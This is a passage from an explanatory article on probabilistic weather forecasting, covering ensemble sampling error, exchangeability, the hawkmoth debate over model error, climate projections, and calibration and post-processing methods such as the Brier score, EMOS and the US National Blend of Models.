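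ECMWF also warns forecasters against extending a trend in forecast probabilities. If the forecast chance of an event was 10% two days ago, 20% yesterday and 30% today, it will not necessarily be 40% tomorrow. If forecasters had good reason to expect 40% tomorrow, they should already forecast 40% today.

Real ensembles only approximate independent draws. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) notes that ECMWF's members came in pairs with opposite starting perturbations. For example, wherever one member's starting temperature was raised, its partner's was lowered by the same amount. Early in the forecast, this pairing makes the average of the members more accurate than the average of 50 independent draws.

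Members can also come in clusters, which has the opposite effect. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) describes a machine-learned ensemble of 7,424 members, 256 from each of 29 separately trained versions of a network. By the formula above, a 34% share of that many members has a standard error of only half a point. But members from the same version have its peculiarities in common. The paper compares the spread between versions with the spread within one, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign that all the members are interchangeable. Yet even at a ratio of one half, the 7,424 members estimate the average forecast only as precisely as about 140 independent members would, because there are only 29 versions.

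### When no member has the event

If none of the 50 ensemble members brings 50 mm of rain to Albany, the raw ensemble probability is 0%, but fifty runs aren't enough to rule the event out. ECMWF suggests that forecasters might use 1–2% when no member predicts the event and 98–99% when all of them do, depending on their statistical assumptions.

One common rule replaces the share *k*/*M* with

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*M* + 2)

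where *k* is the number of members with the event. This is the same as adding two imaginary members, one with the event and one without. It gives 1.9% for no members out of 50 and 98.1% for all of them, and barely changes the 17 wet members, at 34.6%. The rule follows from assuming that, before the count, every chance from 0 to 100% was equally plausible.

That assumption is a bad one for rare events. Suppose that 50 mm of rain falls at some place on one day in a thousand. A forecaster who gave it a 1.9% chance on every day when no member showed it would be predicting about seven such days a year, but the record shows only one every three years or so. It would be better to give the imaginary members the climatological rate, so that each counts as a thousandth of an event. The forecast probability then falls to about 0.004%, which may be too low if the model is poor at producing such storms.

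An event can still be possible when no ensemble member shows it. If an unlimited ensemble would have the event in a share *p* of its runs, all members of a 50-member ensemble miss it with probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, which is the usual 95% upper limit on *p*. A dam operator who sees no dangerous member among 50 therefore can't tell a risk of one in twenty from a risk of one in a thousand.

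### Grid boxes and points

Each ensemble member's rainfall is an average over a grid box, which covers about 80 square kilometres in ECMWF's physical ensemble. A rain gauge or a person is at only one point inside that box.

Suppose that the box average is 2 mm in each of the 17 wet members, and that the other 33 are dry. If the rain comes from a broad front and falls evenly, every point in the box gets 2 mm, and the chance of at least 2 mm at the gauge is also 34%. If it comes from showers that drop 10 mm on a fifth of the box and miss the rest, the chance of at least 2 mm at the gauge is a fifth of 34%, or about 7%. The chance of at least 10 mm is also about 7%, although no member has a box average above 2 mm. On showery days, the raw count tends to overstate the chance of a little rain at a point and understate the chance of a lot.

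### The real atmosphere as one more member

The sampling error measures how well 50 members represent an unlimited ensemble. To treat the share of members that forecast an event as its probability on the real afternoon in Albany, a forecaster also has to assume that the real weather is like one more member.

Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting* (Bröcker and Kantz, 2011) defines uncertain quantities as exchangeable if their joint probability distribution stays the same however they are ordered. If the members are numbered 1 to 50 and the real afternoon 51, and shuffling the numbers would change none of the probabilities, de Finetti's theorem applies to the runs as it did to wet and dry days. Someone who learned that 34% of an endless series of such runs were wet should then give the real afternoon a 34% chance of rain.

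To meet this condition, members must do more than look like real weather. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) explains that they must be exchangeable with the true state as well as with one another. Over many forecasts, they need the same average and variability as the real weather, and two members must resemble each other exactly as much as either resembles what happens. When members are more alike than that, the ensemble is overconfident, and its percentages lie too close to 0 or 100%.

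The reverse also happens. In what climate scientists call the signal-to-noise paradox, the average of the members predicts the real atmosphere better than it predicts one of its own members. *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (2015) examines such a case in the Met Office's seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that governs much of Europe's winter weather. The analysis found a weaker predictable signal in the members than in the real winters. As a check, the researchers substituted one member for the observations, which should have removed the difference. The difference shrank, but the analysis still gave a 95% probability that the signal was weaker in the members. The researchers suspected that the members were not interchangeable with one another, because the runs had started on three different dates.

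Errors that all members share are the most serious threat to the assumption. Suppose the model produces 0.5 mm too much rain in this kind of weather, and 8 of the 17 wet members have between 2 and 2.5 mm. Without the error, only 9 members would count as wet, and the share would be 18% instead of 34%. A thousand more runs would contain the same error and would only make the higher figure look more precise. Perturbing the physics helps when the error is in a perturbed quantity, but every member still has the same grid and largely the same equations.

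Two ensembles with different models can therefore disagree even when both look confident. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, cite Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble predicted landfall in New York very accurately, while the NCEP ensemble predicted that the storm would go out to sea. Counting the members of only one ensemble would not have shown a city official that the other disagreed.

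### Members as clues

Bröcker and Smith (2008), in *From ensemble forecasts to predictive distribution functions*, doubt that the assumption holds for any real ensemble. They propose treating the members as a source of information about the weather instead of as possible versions of it. The forecaster then looks for the probability distribution that best matched the weather following similar ensembles in the past.

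The usual way to make a distribution is kernel dressing, which puts a small bell curve around each member and averages the curves. If five members forecast overnight lows of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5°C, the raw ensemble probability of a low below zero is 0%. With a bell curve of standard deviation 0.8°C around each, part of every curve lies below zero, and the average of those parts gives a probability of 21%.

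Dressing can only widen a distribution, so it makes an ensemble that is already too wide worse. Bröcker and Smith's version, affine kernel dressing, first shifts the whole ensemble and stretches or shrinks it. They fit the size of these adjustments and the width of the curves to past forecasts. They also mix in some climatology. If past lows were on average half a degree colder than the members, the shift raises the chance of frost to 40%. If frost occurs on 20% of nights at that time of year, and climatology gets a tenth of the weight, the final chance is 38%.

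So the same five runs can yield a probability of 0, 21, 40 or 38%. Only the 0% comes from the runs alone, since the other three also depend on a record of earlier forecasts and on the model's errors staying much the same.

### A small error in the equations

Smith, the philosopher Roman Frigg and others have raised a more radical objection. Ensembles account for uncertainty about the starting state, but as Bradley, Frigg and colleagues argue in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, varying the starting state does not account for an error in the model's structure. They hold that in a nonlinear model even a slight structural error can make the probabilities worthless.

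Their main demonstration concerns a pond. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine it stocked with fast-breeding fish. Let *n* stand for the number of fish as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. An apprentice forecaster believes that the next week's value is

*f* = 4 × *n* × (1 − *n*)

The true value is slightly smaller. After some rearranging, the true rule is

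*f* − 0.02 × *f* × (1 − *f*)

The correction never exceeds 0.005, so the apprentice's one-week forecasts are nearly perfect. When both rules start at exactly 0.3, they give 0.840 and 0.837 after one week, 0.022 and 0.025 after four, and 0.448 and 0.345 after eight.

Frigg and colleagues then gave the apprentice an ensemble of 1,024 starting values consistent with the true one, and ran it under both rules. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal slots and took the share of members in each slot as its probability. After two and four weeks the two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well. By the eighth week they barely overlapped, and the apprentice gave high probabilities to outcomes that the true rule made practically impossible. They repeated the experiment from 2,048 randomly chosen starts. At eight weeks the apprentice's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about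 a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first experiment.

Even with perfect knowledge of the starting state, the apprentice would have made wrong forecasts because he was using the wrong rule. The two ensembles looked alike at first and again by weeks 16 and 32, when both had spread out. The apprentice's forecasts were most misleading in between, while his ensemble was still narrow enough to look informative.

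Smaller errors in the probabilities can also lose money. In another experiment the apprentice runs a casino that takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead, when his probabilities still look good. A slot with a 10% chance pays ten times the stake. Nine gamblers, who know nothing that the casino does not, start with £1,000 each. Every round, each bets a tenth of his money on the slots in one band of probabilities, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds seven of them had at least ten times their starting money and two were broke. Of 2,048 such casinos, each starting with £1 million, most failed within a few rounds, and the last after 40. The heaviest losses came from slots that the apprentice thought very unlikely, and so priced at very long odds, when their real chance was much higher.

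As a remedy, Frigg and colleagues tentatively suggest no longer quoting probabilities. If the casino sets its odds as though every event were at least 20% likely, none of the gamblers makes money. But if it treats an event as 95% likely, it must then treat the opposite as 20% likely, and the two add up to 115%. Frigg and colleagues accept this, and conclude that an imperfect model doesn't justify degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. Their 20% minimum resembles ECMWF's 1–2% for events that no member shows, but ECMWF's figure allows only for the small number of members.

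The climate scientist Erica Thompson named the phenomenon the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, the sensitivity to starting conditions that Lorenz found.

### How common the effect is

A single pond is weak evidence about the atmosphere. To argue that the problem is general, Frigg and colleagues used structural stability, a concept from the mathematics of changing systems. A system is structurally stable if any sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its possible histories the same, apart from some stretching. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale showed that some systems cannot be approximated by stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that modellers should have to show that their models are stable before anyone relies on the models' probabilities. They admit that they have no rigorous proof that the probabilities of an unstable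 system must diverge.

Nabergall and colleagues reply that structural instability is a much weaker property than chaos. In a chaotic system, nearly every neighbouring starting state moves away exponentially fast. A system is structurally unstable if every neighbourhood around it, however small, contains just one model whose pattern can't be stretched to match the system's own. The definition doesn't specify how far or how fast that model's forecasts drift. Astronomers predict the solar system extremely well even though it is structurally unstable. The theorems also concern rules that can run backwards, which the apprentice's rule can't, since 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

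They also object to the pond example. They prove that if any bounded function is multiplied by a small enough number and added to a rule like the apprentice's, the one-week error can be kept as small as one likes. The rules close to the apprentice's therefore include some that soon diverge from it and others that stay close to it forever. One example of the first kind doesn't show how often the mistakes modellers actually make are of that kind.

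Their reply weakens the claim that the effect is general, but a forecaster still doesn't know which kind of neighbour the real atmosphere is to his own model. In an earlier draft, Nabergall and colleagues also objected that the term added to the apprentice's rule becomes large outside the range from 0 to 1, but this hardly matters because the pond can't be more than full.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, answered that these criticisms fail, and that model error combined with structural instability limits probability forecasts in principle. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, finds that both sides accept that structural error can be a real worry and disagree mainly about how often it is. Nabergall and colleagues even say that most of the error growth in weather forecasts comes from the model's structure, since forecasts would otherwise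 be improving more slowly. They want to use evidence to decide, case by case, whether structural error is a serious problem.

Forecasters have that evidence for tomorrow's rain. If errors in the model made its 34% worthless, rain would follow such forecasts at a very different rate, such as 10% or 60%, and a few months of records would show the mismatch. Forecasters can then correct the percentage without knowing what is wrong with the equations. The objection is stronger for events so rare that the record holds only a handful.

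### Climate projections

Nobody can yet check forecasts for the 2080s against outcomes. Climate projections also come from whatever models the world's research centres have built, and many of these models share formulas, computer code and probably errors. If 17 of 50 climate models warm by more than 3°C, 34% is a share of models, and it has no clear connection with the probability of that much warming. Weighting the models by their plausibility doesn't fully solve this. Frigg and colleagues point out that nobody can define the set of all possible models or say how to spread probability over it, and a perfect model may not be among those available.

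Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the case against climate models as an argument by analogy with the pond, and look for places where the analogy fails. One is that a climate projection estimates how long-run averages will change under a given path of emissions, rather than the state of the atmosphere on a given date. That change depends little on the starting state. The pond example gives some support, because the apprentice's long-run distribution came out much like the true one. Frigg and colleagues see no reason to expect such agreement in general, least of all for a climate that is itself changing.

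The strength of the objection depends largely on how detailed the projection is. Their main target was UKCP09, a set of British projections from 2009 that gave probabilities for details as fine as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They accepted that people are warming the climate, which they said basic physics and observations also show. Nabergall and colleagues replied in their draft that scientists need models to attribute the warming to a cause. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer argue in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty* that statistical tools can handle model error in many fields, but that the objection exposes serious limits in climate science.

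The philosopher Wendy Parker asks whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A model may be adequate for predicting global temperature but not London's hottest day. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), she argued that agreement among present climate models does not by itself justify much extra confidence, because nobody has shown that the set probably contains a model that gives the right answer to the question being asked. On this view, the spread of model results shows outcomes that scientists can't yet rule out, and the real uncertainty may be wider.

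Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, recommend that scientists state their own judgement of how far a model's results apply to the real climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, already does something like this. It attaches fixed ranges to words, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

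In its 2013 report, the IPCC projected that late-century warming on the highest emissions path was "likely" to be 2.6 to 4.8°C above the 1986–2005 average. This range held the middle 90% of the models' results, but the IPCC gave it a probability of only at least 66%, to allow for errors that the models might share. By the 2021 report, several new models were warming faster than other evidence supported, so the IPCC combined the models with observed warming and with separate estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. It judged that, on an intermediate emissions path, the last two decades of the century would very likely be 2.1 to 3.5°C warmer than 1850–1900. It gave no probability for the emissions path itself.

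## Checking percentages against outcomes and correcting them

Rain forecasters can compare thousands of their past percentages with what happened. Forecasts are calibrated if their percentages match the observed frequencies of rain, and sharp if they are far from the long-term average frequency, towards 0 or 100%. Forecasters usually aim to make their forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

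### A reliability table

A reliability table groups past forecasts by their percentage and shows how often the event occurred. The table below covers 200 invented forecasts of measurable rain in Albany, from a forecaster who used only four percentages.

| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
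| **All** | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Her average forecast was 31% and it rained on 30% of the days, so she was almost right overall. But she was overconfident, because her low percentage was too low and her high ones were too high. Forecasters often plot the first column against the last in a reliability diagram, where calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal. Her points would cross the diagonal at 30% and rise less steeply than the diagonal.

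Two hundred days are too few to show whether the forecasts are miscalibrated. If the 80% forecasts had been right, 13 or fewer wet days in 20 would still have happened about 9% of the time. If the days were independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts would produce a table at least this far off about one time in eight. With the same frequencies over 2,000 days, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the mismatch.

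### The Brier score

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring each forecast by its squared error:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 on a wet day and 0.64 on a dry one. The 200 Albany forecasts average 0.184.

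A forecaster can't expect to improve her score by misstating her opinion. If she believes the chance is 30%, her expected score is 0.21 when she says 30%, 0.25 when she says 50%, and 0.30 when she says 0%. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

In 1973 Allan Murphy, another American meteorologist, showed how to split the average score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

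Reliability is the average squared gap between each percentage and the frequency that followed it, so a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency, and a high value is good. It measures how well the forecaster separated wetter days from drier ones. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. For the Albany table:

reliability = (100 × 0.05² + 40 × 0² + 40 × 0.10² + 20 × 0.15²) ÷ 200 = 0.0055

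resolution = (100 × 0.15² + 40 × 0² + 40 × 0.20² + 20 × 0.35²) ÷ 200 = 0.0315

uncertainty = 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21

These combine to give 0.184 again. Someone who had said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated, with a reliability term of 0. Her resolution would also have been 0, because her forecast never changed, and her score would have been 0.21. Forecasters usually report skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on the score of climatology. The Albany forecaster's skill is 12%.

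If she had said 15, 30, 50 and 65% on the same days, her reliability term would have been 0 and her skill 15%. Her resolution would not have changed, because the days would still have been in the same four groups. Relabelling percentages can correct their calibration but adds no information about the weather.

### Checking a whole ensemble

The Brier score applies to forecasts of one event, such as measurable rain. An ensemble also predicts how much rain will fall or how cold it will get, and forecasters check those predictions with other tools.

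To make a rank histogram, forecasters line up the members from lowest to highest and note where the observed value falls. For example, five members forecasting overnight lows of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5°C leave six possible places, and an observed 0.7°C falls in the fourth. If the real atmosphere is interchangeable with the members, every place is equally likely, and the counts from many forecasts form a flat histogram. An ensemble that is too narrow gives a U shape, because the observation falls outside the members' range too often. One that is too wide gives a dome, and one that is always too warm or too cold gives a slope. Even with a perfect ensemble, the observation falls outside the range on average in 2 cases out of 6 with five members and 2 out of 51 with fifty.

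The spread should also match the typical error of the ensemble average. For a perfect ensemble of *M* members, over many forecasts,

average squared error of the ensemble average = (*M* + 1) ÷ *M* × average variance of the members

Bias can make an ensemble look too narrow. With 50 members and a spread of 2°C, the average variance is 4 and the squared error should be 4.08. Suppose the typical error is 2.5°C, so that the squared error is 6.25. If the forecasts were 1.5°C too warm on average, that bias accounts for 2.25 of the 6.25 and leaves 4.0, almost exactly what the spread implies. The forecaster should then lower the forecasts by 1.5°C and leave the spread alone.

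An ensemble can have a flat rank histogram and a spread that matches its error and still be unreliable. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* examines ensembles whose members stray too far from normal. When such an ensemble forecasts unusual warmth, the real temperature tends to be among the cooler members, and the reverse is true for unusual cold. Over a whole year the two errors cancel, so the problem may not show up in either check. Adjusting the spread to improve these checks can make forecasts worse. The researchers recommend testing the separate conditions for exchangeability directly instead.

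The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score to every possible threshold. For each amount of rain, one takes the forecast probability that the total will be no more than that amount, and subtracts 1 if the real total was no more than that amount or 0 if it was greater. The CRPS is the square of this difference, added up over all amounts. Suppose half the ensemble members have no rain, half have 10 mm, and 10 mm falls. The difference is 0.5 for every amount between 0 and 10 mm, so the score is 0.5² × 10 mm, or 2.5 mm. A single forecast of 5 mm would score 5 mm, the size of its error. If no rain fell, the scores would still be 2.5 mm and 5 mm.

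ECMWF uses the CRPS to judge its upgrades. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports how the November 2024 upgrade affected the operational ensemble. In the northern winter, the score for temperature near the ground improved by 11% one day ahead and 2% ten days ahead, and the score for wind improved by 12% and 6%. The previous version had spread its members too widely in the storm tracks, and the new one reduced that excess by about 10%. The skill of rain forecasts improved much less, by 0.5 to 1% according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026).

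### Nearly 13 million public rain forecasts

Anyone who saves the percentages on public websites can check them against rain gauges. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, did this for two years from November 2008 at 734 stations across the contiguous United States. They collected forecasts every day at 6 p.m. Eastern time from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel (a cable network with a popular website) and CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to other businesses. This gave them 12.8 million pairs of forecast and outcome.

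The National Weather Service and The Weather Channel gave the chance of measurable rain in 12-hour periods, mostly in daytime, and it rained in about 22% of those periods. CustomWeather forecast whole days, and about 31% of them were wet. The table shows results for October to March. Bias is the average forecast minus the observed frequency, in percentage points, so a negative number means the forecasts were too low on average.

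| Days ahead | National Weather Service: bias | Skill | The Weather Channel: bias | Skill | CustomWeather: bias | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | 46.9% | +3.2 | 42.0% | −3.0 | 43.8% |
| 2 | −3.1 | 40.9% | +1.5 | 36.9% | −0.7 | 40.5% |
| 3 | −5.0 | 32.9% | −2.0 | 26.9% | −0.8 | 34.5% |
| 6 | – | – | −3.4 | 11.7% | −2.0 | 15.4% |
| 7 | – | – | −5.0 | 5.6% | −2.1 | −9.9% |
| 8 | – | – | +2.3 | −4.1% | −1.4 | −12.4% |
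| 9 | – | – | +1.6 | −8.0% | −1.0 | −17.1% |

The National Weather Service was more skilful than The Weather Channel on all three days it covered. It had a small advantage in the western states, where its forecast period started up to three hours sooner after the collection time, but it was also ahead in the Northeast, where the periods were identical. Bickel and colleagues conclude that The Weather Channel added no skill to the government's free forecasts. CustomWeather's results are harder to compare because its forecast period was longer. All three had less skill at these short ranges from April to September.

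The National Weather Service's percentages were too low on average, and the bias was larger for forecasts further ahead. Its warm-season forecasts for three days ahead were 6 percentage points too low. Part of this bias may come from the researchers counting every missing percentage as 0%. The website left out 0% chances, but it usually left out 10% chances too.

One day ahead in the warm season, the National Weather Service's 10% and 90% forecasts were well calibrated, and its 20% and 30% forecasts were close. Between 40% and 80%, rain came somewhat more often than forecast, and adding 5 percentage points to those forecasts would have improved them. Rain followed 84% of The Weather Channel's 70% forecasts for the next day, a higher share than for its 80% forecasts. CustomWeather gave its percentages in steps of one point, and for the first six days rain usually became more frequent with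 each step up.

The Weather Channel also avoided 50%, because it thought people would take it to mean that the forecasters didn't know. A 50% chance is more than twice the usual frequency of rain, so it is a strong statement. Eight days ahead, the Weather Channel's most common forecast was 60%, and it gave that figure on more than a fifth of the days that turned out dry. Its forecasters rarely changed the computer's forecasts for more than six days ahead. For days eight and nine, a user would have done better to assume the average frequency of rain every day.

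The weather is harder to predict further ahead, but the percentages can stay calibrated if the forecaster keeps them closer to climatology, the long-term frequency of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008) made this point in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, a study of about 169,000 forecasts. For The Weather Channel's forecasts nine days ahead, the frequency of rain ranged only from 12% to 32%, whatever percentage the website had shown. Calibrated forecasts would have stayed within that range.

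The same study found errors that people had introduced. Rain followed only 5.5% of The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of a 20% chance. Forecasters changed the percentages indirectly, by editing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the numbers to fit. The program apparently treated all chances below 30% as nearly the same, because they all meant a dry forecast.

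### Why raw ensembles tend to be overconfident

Raw ensemble probabilities usually err in the same direction as the Albany forecaster's. ECMWF tells users that low probabilities are often too low and high ones often too high. This happens mainly because all the members share some errors.

A small ensemble looks overconfident even if it has no faults. Suppose it rains on 30% of days at random, and each of ten members independently forecasts rain on 30% of days. On some days six members will forecast rain by chance, giving a raw ensemble probability of 60%, but it will rain on only 30% of those days. The effect is usually much weaker in practice because real weather is partly predictable and most ensembles are larger, but it still biases estimates of how reliable an ensemble is. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) sets out ways to correct for this bias.

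Percentages can also be wrong when forecasters combine hours. If each of six hours has a 20% chance of rain and the hours are independent, the chance of rain at some point is 74%. If all the rain comes from one system that wets either every hour or none, the chance is 20%. In practice, wet hours cluster. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) compared a neural network with a simple method that drew the rain for each hour independently. The simple method consistently overestimated the chance that the six-hour total would exceed a given amount.

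Some ensembles, such as ECMWF's machine-learned one, spread too widely instead, so forecasters have to measure an ensemble's errors before they correct them.

### Regression on past forecasts

Post-processing statistically corrects model output using past forecasts and the outcomes that followed. A common method for a yes-or-no event is logistic regression, which works with odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 80% means odds of 4.

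Suppose that the four percentages in the Albany table came from counting ensemble members. A formula that fits the table well is

corrected odds = 0.75 × (raw odds)^0.66

A raw 80% has odds of 4. Raising 4 to the power 0.66 gives 2.5, and multiplying by 0.75 gives about 1.87, or 65%. The formula also turns 10% into 15% and 60% into 49%, and leaves 30% unchanged. For a raw 90%, which isn't in the table, it gives 76%. The power of 0.66 corrects the overconfidence by moving the odds closer to even, and the factor of 0.75 lowers every percentage a little.

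The formula should do well on the days used to fit it, so a fair test needs other days. Forecasters often base the regression on the average rainfall across ensemble members as well as, or instead of, the share of members with rain.

### Ensemble model output statistics

For quantities such as temperature, forecasters can correct the whole distribution. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) replaces the members with a single bell curve, whose centre and width depend on the ensemble:

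centre = *a*₀ + *a*₁ × ensemble average

variance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × variance of the members

Forecasters choose the four numbers that give the lowest average CRPS over past forecasts. If the ensemble's spread is only weakly related to the size of its errors, *b*₁ is near zero and the curve has about the same width every day.

If an ensemble has an average high of 32°C and a spread of 1.5°C, a bell curve with those values gives a 91% chance of a high above 30°C. If past forecasts were half a degree too warm, the centre moves to 31.5°C and the chance falls to 84%. If the variance is also corrected to *b*₀ + *b*₁ times the ensemble variance, with *b*₀ = 1 and *b*₁ = 1.5, it rises from 2.25 to about 4.4 and the chance falls to 76%.

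Rainfall can't be negative and is often exactly zero, so a bell curve doesn't suit it. *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013) adapts the method to rain amounts.

Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, applied EMOS to temperature forecasts for British weather stations, fitting it to October 2024 and testing it on the following three months. Calibration improved ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble about as much as it improved physical ones. They also blended that ensemble with the Met Office's detailed British ensemble, giving 80% of the weight to whichever was better. The Met Office ensemble was more accurate up to four days ahead and the machine-learned one at five, but the blend beat both at every range. They used the same three months to decide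 which ensemble was better and to test the blend, so the results slightly overstate the blend's accuracy.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging puts a probability curve around each corrected forecast, as kernel dressing does, but gives the curves different weights:

probability of the event = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + …

Here *p*₁ is the probability given by the curve around the first forecast, and the weights add up to 1. Forecasters set the weights by how well each model's curve matched the weather over a recent period. If three models give 90%, 80% and 30%, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined probability is 75%. Members that differ only in their random perturbations get equal weights, since none is expected to be more accurate than the others.

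An average of perfectly calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated itself, as *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) notes, citing a proof from 2010. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two calibrated forecasters with unrelated kinds of evidence both say 80%. Their combined evidence implies a 94% chance of rain, so the average of 80% is too cautious. Forecasters can correct for this by recalibrating the average.

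Correcting each quantity separately can also make a forecast physically inconsistent. A model that produces too much rain may also produce too much cloud and temperatures that are too low, and ECMWF advises calibrating such quantities jointly if possible. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020), a review of the field, finds blended probabilities efficient for most purposes. For river models, which need realistic sequences of rain over a whole area, it recommends blending the forecast rainfall itself.

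### The US National Blend of Models

The National Weather Service uses several of these methods together in its National Blend of Models. In *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*, Manikin and Rudack (2026) stress that the Blend is a combination of corrected output from many models and ensembles, not a model. It updates every hour and reaches 11 days ahead. Across the contiguous United States, it is the official forecast for days four to seven, with only minor edits. For earlier days, local forecasters start from the Blend and make their own changes.

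For temperature and wind, the Blend's software tracks each model's errors over the past 60 to 120 days, subtracts them, and gives more weight to the models that have done best recently. There is no map of true values for the chance of rain, because on any day it either rains or doesn't, so forecasters and researchers chose fixed weights for it. Manikin and Rudack call those choices very subjective and say the team is trying to improve them using measures of performance.

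*The U.S. National Blend of Models for Statistical Postprocessing* (Hamill, Engle and colleagues, 2017) describes how an earlier version of the blend produced the chance of rain in 12 hours. The main step was quantile mapping, which replaces a forecast amount with the observed amount that is equally rare at that place. Suppose a model forecasts at least 1 mm on 30% of days at some place, and measurable rain, meaning at least 0.25 mm, falls there on 30% of days. A forecast of 1 mm then becomes 0.25 mm, and smaller forecasts no longer count as rain. This removes excess drizzle and so lowers the share of ensemble members that forecast rain.

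Sixty days of forecasts for a single place were too few for this, so the researchers added data from places with similar terrain and rainfall. They also used forecasts from neighbouring points, added random noise to each member, counted the wet members and smoothed the resulting map.

Hamill and colleagues tested their correction method on forecasts from April to early July 2016, using the US and Canadian ensembles. On one day in April, the uncorrected US ensemble gave a 100% chance of rain over much of Texas five days ahead, while the Canadian one did not. Quantile mapping made the percentages much more reliable and more skilful. Adding noise then improved calibration substantially but skill only slightly, because it also made the forecasts less sharp. The final forecasts had a skill of about 45% for 12 to 24 hours ahead, 29% at around four days and 13% at around seven. Their highest percentages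 were still slightly too high. Hamill and colleagues suspect that the model's errors had changed with the season during the 60 days of past forecasts used for the correction.

Short training periods cause similar trouble elsewhere in the Blend. In the first heat wave of a year, the software is still correcting for errors from late winter and early spring, and it can raise forecasts that are already very hot. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the National Blend of Models (NBM) to version 5.0.14* (2026) announced a fix in July for abnormal temperatures, which had occurred especially along coasts and when the seasons changed. A longer record helps. *Improving National Blend of Models Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts* used about 20 years of reforecasts (forecasts for past dates made with the present model) and got more reliable rain percentages than the raw ensemble.

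The current major version of the National Blend of Models, 5.0, came into operation on 5 May 2026. According to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026), it adds machine-learned forecasts and gives more weight to high-resolution models when computing rain and snow probabilities. It also makes the Blend's single-value forecasts consistent with its percentages, which they could previously contradict. In one snowstorm, the single forecast of total snowfall was higher than the Blend's 99th percentile at 777 of 8,309 sites.

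### What calibration does not settle

Pooling forecasts from different places can hide errors. If rain follows 40% of the 30% forecasts in Seattle and 20% of those in Phoenix, and both cities have the same number of these forecasts, the combined record shows perfect calibration, even though the forecasts are too low for Seattle and too high for Phoenix. Pooling different seasons, or calm and stormy weather, can hide errors in the same way.

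Pooling places with different climates can also make a forecaster appear skillful when she is not. Suppose it rains on 50% of days in one town and 10% in another, for an overall frequency of 30%. A forecaster who says 50% every day in the first town and 10% every day in the second has a Brier score of 0.17. Compared with a pooled climatology of 30%, which scores 0.21, she appears to have a skill of 19%, more than the Albany forecaster's 12%, though she has told each town only its own average. To reduce this problem, Hamill and colleagues compared each place with its own climatology for the month. They did not use the stricter calculations that guard against it more fully, because they were interested in whether each step improved the forecasts.

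Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so even a long record of it doesn't show that a percentage is the only right one for a particular day. In the earlier Albany example, if Wednesday has a west wind and falling pressure, a forecaster who goes only by the month says 25%, one who also checks the wind says 30%, and one who checks the barometer too says 45%. All three can be perfectly calibrated over the years. The one who uses the most information will have the best Brier score in the long run, but if Wednesday stays dry, the forecaster who said 25% will have the best score for that day.

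## What a chance of rain refers to

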